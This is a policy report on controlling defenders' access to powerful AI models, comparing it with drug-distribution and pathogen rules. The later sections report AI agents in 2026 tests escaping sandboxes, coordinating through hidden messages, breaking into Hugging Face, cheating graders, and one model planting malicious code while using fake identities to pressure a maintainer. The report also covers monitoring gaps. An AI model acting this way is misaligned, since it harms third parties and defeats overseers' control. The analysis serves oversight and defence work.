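In a separate complaint, the Justice Department alleges that AmerisourceBergen designed its monitoring program knowing that it would report fewer orders. It alleges that the program flagged an order only if both its size and its pattern were unusual, or if the pattern was extraordinarily unusual, and that poorly trained warehouse staff reviewed many of the flagged orders. The company maintains that it substantially complied with the law. In a statement to The Record, carried by Legal Newsline, it said that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying necessary medicines and preventing diversion.

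The company has a point, because a distributor that stops too many orders leaves patients without pain relief. But it also earns money on every order it fills, and if it finds an order suspicious, it has to give up the sale and invite an investigation. Penalties came too late to change that incentive. The three distributors eventually agreed to settle for up to $21 billion, according to Carrier Management (2025), but the West Virginia suit over sales that began in 2006 was still in court almost two decades later.

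The DEA did sometimes punish poor monitoring. Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, screened orders with an algorithm, reviewed some of the flagged orders by hand and reported those it considered suspicious. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke the company's registration for failing to meet the reporting requirement. An automated monitoring system therefore does not satisfy the duty unless the company follows up on what the system finds.

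### What carries over to AI models

How much of drug law applies to a model depends on whether the provider hosts it. Someone using a hosted model has "no local copy of the software to modify" (*Structured access*, 2022), so the provider keeps more control over the model than a drug distributor has over pills it has shipped.

| Feature of drug law | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
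| Scheduling | Carries over, if someone updates the ratings as models change | Can guide the decision to release, but cannot reverse it |
| Registration | Carries over | Covers the first recipient, but not people who get copies |
| Order forms | Carry over as logs of who requested what | Record only the first transfer |
| Quotas | Carry over weakly, as limits on users or requests | Do not carry over, because copying is nearly free |
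| Inventories | Can count accounts and login keys, but not answers people have saved | Do not carry over, because a stolen copy leaves no shortage |
| Theft reports | Carry over to stolen logins | Work only if someone notices the copying |
| Suspicious-order reports | Carry over | Do not carry over, because only the person running the model sees its use |

The two scheduling questions are fairly easy to adapt to AI models: how much could the model help someone cause harm, and do defenders have a legitimate use for it? The answer to the first depends partly on what open models can already do. It will therefore change much faster than it does for a drug, so each AI rating needs an expiry date.

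Under the HALT Fentanyl Act, if the government adds a substance to Schedule I, a scientist who is already studying it and already has a Schedule I research registration can continue, as long as they apply within 90 days for permission to study it. AI providers could do the same for verified users when controls get stricter. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology requests, professional biologists had to wait for an access program. A provider that had already verified biologists among its customers could let them keep working while it reviewed their cases.

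Registration needs more follow-up than the DEA gave it. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply to its cyber program after seven days, which is reasonable if the person only lacked a document. Someone who lost access for misuse should have to show what has changed. Providers also need to learn about misuse on other platforms, which is why Feldman and colleagues want them to share lists of excluded users.

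Quotas work poorly even for hosted models. A pharmacy needs a steady flow of pills to supply a large illegal market, but an attacker may need only one working exploit. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users per organization reduce how many people could misuse an account, but not how much harm one of them could do. For the same reason, a provider that looks only for heavy use will miss dangerous users and bother busy defenders.

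A provider should instead compare what customers do with what it approved them to do. Suppose the eight-person firm that tests hospitals and regional banks starts asking for exploits against a foreign port operator. The number of requests might be ordinary even though the target is unusual for this firm. The provider could pause that work and ask the firm for the port operator's written permission. If the firm produced it, the provider would record the explanation and restore access; otherwise, it would report the case.

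An inspector can detect stolen drugs by counting tablets, but a count can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file is still there. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, warned that a model stolen or leaked even once could be impossible to contain, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). He gave the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company could not remove from the internet after it leaked. The comparison with drug law therefore strengthens the case for keeping dangerous models hosted. For weights that have to leave the provider, dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison because they also reproduce. Regulators control pathogens partly by screening staff and inspecting sites.

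### Who should have to report?

The company that hosts the model should have the distributor's duty to report, because it can see what customers do and stop them. The host is often the developer, as with OpenAI's Daybreak. If a cloud company runs the model, it should have the duty unless the developer receives enough information to do the monitoring. Their contract should name one of them as responsible, so that neither assumes the other is watching. A customer's administrator should also have to report stolen logins and suspected misuse. OpenAI already requires its biology customers to report these within 24 hours.

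A host under this duty could agree to keep no records only if something else detected misuse. It could instead store a hospital security team's requests in encrypted form, for example, and open them only after an automated warning.

The reporting duty would not apply to people who run altered models at home. It could apply to companies that rent out such models, but sites that cater to criminals would not want to report their customers. A platform that distributes weights could record who downloads them, but it couldn't track how they use them afterwards.

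Existing AI laws offer only part of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that all five EU provisions on reporting AI incidents place the duty on the provider. Elsewhere in its sample, which excludes the US and China, no provider has a binding duty in force to report serious incidents. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to report immediately if an AI incident threatens the wider financial system, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty for failing to report. Incident reports also tend to come after something has gone wrong, whereas a suspicious-order report is meant to prevent harm.

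The opioid record suggests that the duty to report needs a penalty for noncompliance, even if no harm follows. Feldman and colleagues rely more on reputation, arguing that a host will want to avoid the backlash from a well-known case of misuse, but they acknowledge that competition may make a host reluctant to cut off a customer. One person's subscription is worth little to a large AI company, so the company has less reason than a drug distributor to ignore a suspicious account. It has much more reason to be lenient with a large corporate customer.

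The penalty for failing to report a customer should depend on how likely the regulator is to find out. Suppose a host earns $200,000 a year from a customer and would lose that money by reporting it. If the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $4 million for staying silent to cost more, on average, than reporting. If audits raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $400,000 is enough. Hosts should have to record each time they loosen a customer's monitoring limits, why they did so, and who approved it, so that audits can detect the practice at issue in the West Virginia case.

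A host that is penalized only for failing to report suspicious activity will report almost everything, and honest defenders will lose access whenever they do something unusual. The law should therefore let the host clear a warning by investigating it and recording why the activity was legitimate. Each report should explain what looked wrong, which the DEA's rules did not require. Hosts should also lose nothing for a mistaken report made in good faith.

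Someone in government then has to read the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that reporting systems work well when reports reach agencies with relevant expertise and enough staff to review them. A report about hacking should go to people who can recognize an attack in progress, and a report about pathogens should go to biosecurity specialists. Both kinds of report should go into a shared database from the start, because a user who splits a project between two providers may look harmless to each of them.

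## What can the rules for dangerous pathogens teach?

The US rules for dangerous pathogens are a better guide than drug law for controlling copies of a model's weights because pathogens, like weights, can be copied. A thief can grow more from a few stolen drops and leave no visible shortage. Two features of the rules would also improve access programs for hosted models. The government checks every person as well as every institution, and each institution has a named official who answers for compliance. But the rules rely on a fixed list of organisms, and a fixed list is a poor way to decide which AI models to control. Nobody knows how many attacks the rules have prevented.

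### How the Select Agent Program works

Select agents are microbes and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list has more than 60 entries, including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Department of Agriculture, controls who may possess, use or transfer these agents. A scientist with a weakened strain can ask the program to exclude it from the rules. If the program agrees, it publishes the decision so that others can use the strain too. The program reported only one new request for 2024, involving African swine fever virus, and refused it.

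A laboratory that wants to study the plague bacterium has to register, naming the agent, the rooms, the people and the planned work. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. The laboratory usually has to renew its registration every three years, and needs approval to add a room, an agent or a research objective. It also appoints a responsible official, who has the authority to act for the institution, makes sure it follows the rules and arranges yearly internal inspections.

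The FBI checks everyone who will have access, including the responsible official, by searching electronic records for anything that makes them a "restricted person" under the law. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) lists eight categories of restricted person, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and most citizens of countries that the US considers sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts three years.

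Stricter rules apply to "Tier 1" agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, whose deliberate misuse could do the most damage. A laboratory must assess each person's suitability before giving them access to these agents, and keep assessing them afterwards. It must also brief staff every year on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior. The laboratory needs three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. About half of the registered organizations are approved for Tier 1 agents.

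The Federal Select Agent Program must approve each transfer of an agent in advance, and only a registered organization can receive it. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. According to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspension can apply to a single agent, researcher or area, so one team's failure need not close a whole institution. Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately.

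| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organizations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

The incident figures are less alarming than they look. In one of the nine losses, the laboratory found the missing agent, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. A release can be a needlestick or a spill, and none of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Unregistered organizations, such as diagnostic laboratories that did not know what a patient's sample contained, reported 190 of the releases.

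Registration can take years. One of the seven applications that the program approved in 2024 dated from 2019. But hospitals and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a sample do not have to wait. They notify the program, and then register, send the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. AI providers could similarly give temporary access to a company that is being hacked, and complete the full checks later.

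### How the rules developed

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He faxed false information on a fake letterhead, and the collection mailed the vials to his home. Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about a delay and described his planned experiments. Owning the bacteria was legal, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

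Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring the government to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one they already had. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax. Morse, who worked at the CDC and helped design the 1996 framework, says the CDC's list of laboratories was probably incomplete. An AI developer that recorded each new download of its weights, but not who already had copies, would have the same problem.

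The USA PATRIOT Act barred restricted persons from possessing select agents in October 2001. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 then extended registration to everyone who possessed an agent, and added inspections and vetting of individuals. At first, the same controls applied to every agent, which made research on the less dangerous ones unnecessarily difficult. A 2010 executive order led to the stricter tier. The order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directs agencies to match security to risk and to limit the harm to legitimate work.

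### The authorized insider

The letters killed five people and sickened 17. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, sent them alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a scientific committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account but not conclusive.

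If the FBI is right, the attacker's job gave him access to anthrax, so he did not need to deceive a supplier or break into a building. Checking the stock would not have helped much either. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes a 2002 review in which security specialists from Sandia National Laboratories warned that a worker could hide a theft by growing more of the pathogen. The laboratory's personnel database also omitted 213 employees and still included 80 who had left.

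There had been warning signs. According to a court-ordered review of Ivins's psychiatric history, covered in CBS News' *Panel* in 2011, he had left that history off his annual medical forms. He had named a psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Colleagues who noticed him deteriorating in his last months at the laboratory did not report it. In PBS's *Government Details How Anthrax Investigation Led to Army Scientist*, a federal prosecutor said door records also showed that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before each mailing. The laboratory had these records, but their significance became clear only in the later investigation.

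The FBI records check introduced after the attacks might not have stopped Ivins. The panel concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, but the legal ban covers mental illness only after a formal ruling or commitment to an institution. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents are meant to catch cases the ban misses. In 2009, however, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the programs laboratories had set up to counter insider threats.

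Because dangerous insiders are very rare, such assessments can flag far more honest people than dangerous ones. If two of 9,000 people with access were dangerous, an assessment that caught half of the dangerous people and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would catch one person and flag about 180 honest ones. A worrying result should therefore lead to a conversation or closer supervision before anyone loses access. Otherwise, honest staff will have good reason to hide their problems.

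AI access programs rely heavily on employers to vet insiders, whereas the Select Agent Program requires a government check on each person. A similar rule makes sense for the few people with access to the most dangerous models, but checking thousands of malware analysts this way would cost a lot and probably catch very few attackers.

Providers should not copy the government's criteria, either. Of the 18 people denied access in 2024, seven were in the US unlawfully and six had a serious conviction. These facts are easy to look up, but they are poor evidence of whether someone plans to misuse a pathogen, let alone an AI model. A ban based on nationality would also exclude many honest defenders abroad. Providers would learn more by checking what a person's job requires and whether a supervisor will confirm it.

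### Live anthrax from a registered laboratory

In May 2015, a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that was registered to work with anthrax. Dugway killed spores with radiation so that others could use them to develop and test detection equipment. The radiation did not always kill every spore, and Dugway's tests, which used only a small part of each batch, missed survivors. Over about a decade, Dugway had sent live spores to dozens of laboratories in the US and abroad, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

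Registration made Dugway subject to inspection, but its method for killing spores was still unreliable. Because Dugway mistakenly treated live spores as dead, the shipments also bypassed the controls on transfers. Shipments of dead spores do not need approval, and their recipients do not have to be registered.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by releasing a model's weights after "unlearning" that only hid the dangerous knowledge. Before a developer exempts a model from controls, someone outside the team that made it safe should try to restore the dangerous ability.

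### What the rules cost research

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules had hindered research in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, leaving out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They compared the totals with the research funding recorded in two databases. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse gives the results.

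| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman said the cost of research had risen by a factor of perhaps five for anthrax and two for Ebola. The rules cannot explain the whole increase, because *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If the same general trend affected all three organisms, dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

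Even these lower figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research funded or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding grew after the attacks, and new money can take years to produce papers. But a count of papers misses projects that scientists never started because of the rules.

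The rules did not drive scientists out of the field as a whole. The number of papers published each year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and newcomers arrived, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Most of the scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed said collaboration had grown, but nearly all complained about paperwork. In a separate survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

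AI providers could measure the burden of their own controls much better. They could time a group of defenders on ordinary tasks before introducing a new check, then introduce it for some customers a few months before others. Attributing a difference between the groups to the check would be much easier than attributing the change in anthrax papers to the law.

### What the rules prevented

The program's safety record is good. It reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among workers and no reported illness in the general public since the program began in 2003. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. In the same period, they made 3,412 transfers and had one confirmed loss, a shipment that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility.

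This record does not show how many attacks the rules stopped. Biological attacks were rare before the rules existed, so a long period without one proves little. A thief can grow more from a small sample, and a laboratory may not notice that such a small amount is missing. The program does not suggest that any of the 18 people it turned away in 2024 were planning an attack. Some dangerous people may never have applied because they knew about the checks, but nobody can count them.

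The rules do make it harder to get a pathogen by some routes. A private citizen with a fake letterhead could no longer legally order plague bacteria, and a supplier that sent them without approval would break the law. The Sandia review cited a 2001 study that found 11 earlier cases in which terrorists or other groups outside government had obtained biological agents from legitimate collections. The number of people with access has also fallen, from more than 13,000 at the end of 2012 to 8,902 at the end of 2024. That leaves fewer insiders who could misuse a pathogen, but it may also mean a loss of useful research.

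The rules help least with agents that anyone with some training can find in nature. According to Morse, the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman accept that controls contribute to security for the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, but see limited benefit for organisms that people can isolate from soil or animals. Controls on closed AI models are likewise less useful because people can use open-weight models instead.

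### Which rules fit weights and which fit hosted models

Possession rules would work best for the rare laboratory that holds a copy of a closed model's weights. For example, a government biosecurity laboratory that has to run a model on a network with no outside connection could register the machines, the project and each person with access. It would need approval before moving a copy, and the new holder would have to be registered. Inspectors could visit without notice to check that the machines were still isolated and that the access list was up to date.

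Even under these rules, model weights would be harder to control than a pathogen. A laboratory that leaves the Select Agent Program must document that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered organization. A laboratory could document that it had deleted a model, but no inspector could be certain that every copy was gone. Two of the program's reports to the FBI in 2024 concerned agents found outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory. Copies of weights could similarly turn up in backups or on old machines.

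Most possession rules would not apply to customers of a hosted model, because they have no weights to store, transfer or destroy. But the provider does hold weights, including those of helpful-only models, which refuse almost no requests. It should apply the strictest of these rules to its own staff, because an employee who copied such a model could do far more damage than a customer who misused an account.

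A responsible official would be useful for both arrangements. OpenAI already asks biology customers to name someone who oversees use of its program, but the official at a pathogen laboratory has a stronger position. The FBI has checked them, they can act for the whole institution, and the institution needs approval to replace them. The pathogen program approved 46 such changes in 2024. An AI provider could require an official who can suspend any user at once, even a senior one, and who tells the provider when they leave the job. The institution should also name a deputy who can act on reports of misuse when the official is away.

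The role works only if the official is independent of the people they supervise. Very small customers could therefore name an outside contact, such as a client's security officer or a professional body, that agrees to receive the provider's warnings.

### Lists, capabilities and tasks

With a list of names, a scientist can look up an organism and know at once whether the rules apply. This works because an organism's dangerous properties usually change slowly. The law requires a review of the list only every two years. OpenAI released four cyber models in 2026, so a list of AI models reviewed on that schedule would quickly go out of date.

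Lists also leave out some dangerous things. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the Select Agent Program covers the whole genome of a listed virus but not shorter sequences that may also be cause for concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes a wider "streetlight effect", in which each part of the US system acts only on the problems its existing tools can address. An AI model may also become more dangerous under the same name if someone gives it better software tools or trains it on new data.

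Controls on AI should therefore depend mainly on what a model can do. But capability tests cost money, experts disagree about what the results mean, and customers cannot run them to find out which rules apply. A developer or regulator could use the tests to decide which models need controls, then publish a list of those models. Users would know which models are controlled, and the publisher could update the list within days of new test results.

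The risk also depends on the task, so the Select Agent Program requires even registered laboratories to get separate approval before doing a few "restricted experiments", such as giving an agent resistance to a drug if that could make the disease harder to control. In 2024, the program received two such requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

AI providers could follow the same approach for verified users. A virologist might get detailed answers about published research as soon as a provider approves their account, but need separate approval for a project to change how a virus spreads. A security tester could study ordinary software freely but need permission for each test of a power grid. Anthropic's Specialized Access does not require approval for each test. Providers should keep the list of restricted tasks short, as the pathogen program does, so that experts have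 time to examine each request and defenders can do most of their work without asking.

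## What goes wrong after access is granted, and what detects it?

After a provider approves a defender, people may misuse the model or pass on their access, or the model may exceed its authority. In the most serious incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026, models exceeded their authority while AI developers or official testers ran them with reduced safeguards. Better monitoring probably would have helped, but stricter vetting would not have, because the users were already trusted. Logs help detect failures by people and by models, but even complete logs do not show what an approved user intends.

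### People who conceal their location or purpose

In 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of several researchers whose work looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on New York Times reporting. One researcher, in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, connected through computers in the US and used an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads.

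Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant any harm, but it acted because they combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. That is a sensible basis for closing an account, since a false location is much easier to prove than a plan to build a weapon. But the concealment is weak evidence of such a plan, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude. A provider would need better evidence before telling other companies that these people were dangerous.

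Nothing in the published account suggests that the researchers had a low-refusal variant, but similar methods could work against an access program. Identity checks should stop automatically generated accounts. They are less effective against misuse through a shared platform, because the provider checks the platform, which then decides who can send requests through it. A provider that approves such a platform should require it to label each request by user, so the provider can suspend one person without cutting off everyone else.

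It is unclear how often people divert access from defender programs. Providers do not appear to publish how many approved accounts they have closed for misuse. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a program with few known cases has honest members or poor monitoring.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face's security team investigated in July 2026 came from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their exercises. Most of the harmful activity came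 from an unreleased research model.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they could have changed Hugging Face's private source code, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. The agents also took full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

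Part of the cause was that many of the exercises may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already found the expected answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

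Agents also adopted one another's goals. One recognized that it should not harm real systems and paused, but continued when another agent messaged it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI found that one of the model's training runs had reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more common during the run.

A defender could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose a penetration tester tells an agent to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but the flaw is unreachable in practice. An agent that never gives up may start trying to exploit other systems. The instructions should name the permitted targets and allow the agent to report that it could not do the task.

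The tests lacked both refusals and the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. When OpenAI later reran such exercises with those instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A provider can therefore reduce refusals for an approved team while keeping instructions about scope and automatic review of risky actions.

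### How Claude Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project

Later in July, UK AISI had a similar incident. It asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

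Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

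AISI had opened the sandbox's internet connection so that the agents could download tools. The agents used it for something else, but they did not break out of the sandbox. Mistakes in some task instructions had led agents to believe that they could not succeed without exceeding the task's scope. These mistakes do not fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 also exceeded its scope in some runs where it had everything it needed.

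The model might have believed that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by recreating the exercise with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers, so a defender should not rely on a model to recognize where an authorized test ends.

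AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested. But approved defenders got Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes, so their access is closer to what AISI tested. A defender who also gives the model open internet access recreates much of AISI's setup.

### Why monitoring missed the warning signs

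OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

An OpenAI team had also noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the managers who responded did not know how significant those signs were. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

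AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned behavior began. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and is now building one.

Another gap in detection is an incomplete search of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts, including one from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

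Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. People could not have read that many transcripts, but they could have checked much earlier whether the first search covered every test with an internet connection.

All three organizations had some way to detect the problem but did not apply it to all the relevant activity. Before a provider or customer runs a low-refusal variant, it should list every place where the model will run and confirm that a monitor covers each one. Someone must also have the authority to act on an alert. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under an equivalent rule for customers, the provider should pause a single agent where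 possible, because suspending the whole account could harm a hospital that is fighting off an intruder.

### Can training keep a model within its scope?

To test whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within its authorized targets, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment and surrounded it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counted as a violation. Riley reports the results:

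| Model | Instructions about safety | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Included | 0% |

At these rates, 1,000 runs without instructions would produce about 55 violations from the older model and fewer than one from the newer. The result also suggests that a model can refuse fewer requests without going outside its task more often. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses far more requests than GPT-5.6-Cyber, yet it went after decoys in over half of its runs in the similar test described earlier. The settings of the two tests may have differed.

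Even a violation rate of 0.07% per run gives about a 50% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs. Agents that can communicate are not independent, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so one violation could lead to many more. The zero result also doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had seen none in 1,400 runs, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.2%.

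OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, so a good score may not predict how the model behaves in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider whether the model detected that it was being tested. That warning concerns Astra, from which OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber.

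Daybreak Red customers who still use the older model have more reason to limit what their agents can reach.

### Which controls address which failures?

No single control covers every failure, and several protect only the login.

| Failure | What could prevent it | What could reveal it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor applies | Identity and business verification | An outside audit of past approvals | A front company with a real business history |
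| A thief steals a login | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, approved networks | Logs that show unfamiliar locations or work | A thief who controls an approved user's computer |
| An employee lends an account | Hardware keys, and seat caps that limit the number of users | Logs that show unrelated projects or implausible working hours | An employee who sends requests on an outsider's behalf |
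| An approved user attacks a system without permission | Proof of permission for each target | Logs compared with the approved work, or a report from the victim | Forged permission, or a false account of the target |
| A user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts | Separate approval for each sensitive project | Logs kept for months and compared across accounts | Parts of the project done with another provider or an open model |
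| The model exceeds its authority | Limits on outgoing connections, and clear instructions about scope | Monitoring that can stop the agent as it works | Harm through a connection that the task requires |
| Staff overlook or ignore a warning | Rules about who must stop the work | An outside audit of alerts and responses | Activity that nobody recorded |

Limits on incoming requests are easy to confuse with limits on outgoing connections. OpenAI's default rule for GPT-6 Cyber controls which networks may send requests to the model, but not what an agent can reach while carrying out a request. In both July incidents, the harm came through outgoing connections. Anthropic addresses this danger directly by requiring customers with Red Team Access to limit outgoing traffic, but customers have to set those limits correctly. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) similarly argues that a vendor's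 approval does not make a company ready to use AI for cybersecurity.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. If a customer replaces its keys every seven days, and a thief is equally likely to steal one at any time, a stolen key works for three and a half days on average. That is longer than the roughly two days OpenAI's agents needed to get from exposed user credentials to broad access inside Hugging Face. A key that expires after an hour would give a thief about 30 minutes on average, although a thief who still controlled the user's computer could take the next key too.

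Seat caps limit how many people can use an account, but one person can run many agents. A provider could also limit how many agents an account runs at once, and raise that limit for a customer with a large network to defend.

Outside audits have so far mostly followed incidents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organization, investigated the behavior of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and AISI said it intended to have METR review its own incident. Preparing Anthropic's records for an audit revealed that transcripts were missing, which suggests that an audit can help even before the auditor reads anything. Regular audits of access programs could examine a sample of approvals, alerts and closed accounts without waiting for an incident.

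Revoking access to a hosted model stops further use but cannot undo what the user or model has already done. Revocation can be fast. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the June export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. A provider that wants to suspend one user without disrupting a whole security team has to build that ability in advance.

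### Can a provider audit work that it may not record?

Zero data retention removes most of the evidence in the table's third column. A provider can still scan a request as it arrives, block it and close the account. But afterwards, nobody can check whether the scan was right, trace a victim's complaint to an account, or search past requests for a pattern the provider learned to recognize later.

Such patterns can go unnoticed for months, as they did in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents left their first message on May 12, and the alert that led to the full investigation came 68 days later. Anthropic found the January case more than six months after it happened. If either company had deleted its records after 30 days, Anthropic's default retention period for Mythos customers, it would have lost important evidence. These records came from internal and partner-built tests, so misuse by customers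 may take more or less time to detect.

Defenders have strong reasons to object to such records. Hugging Face's logs, for example, contained stolen credentials. A provider that stores every defender's requests also collects descriptions of many companies' unfixed flaws in one place. The July incident showed that an AI company's internal systems can be breached, although it did not expose OpenAI's customer data.

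Storage that the customer controls could resolve much of this conflict. Anthropic plans to offer it to some organizations. One workable design would have these steps:

1. The provider scans each request and answer automatically but does not keep the text.
2. It sends an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting the copy before an agreed date.
3. It keeps a short receipt with the account, the time, the result of the scan and a hash of the copy, which would no longer match if someone altered it.
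4. After a serious alert or a victim's complaint, it asks for the relevant records. The customer must hand them over within a day or lose access.
5. An outside auditor regularly picks some receipts and checks that the matching records exist.

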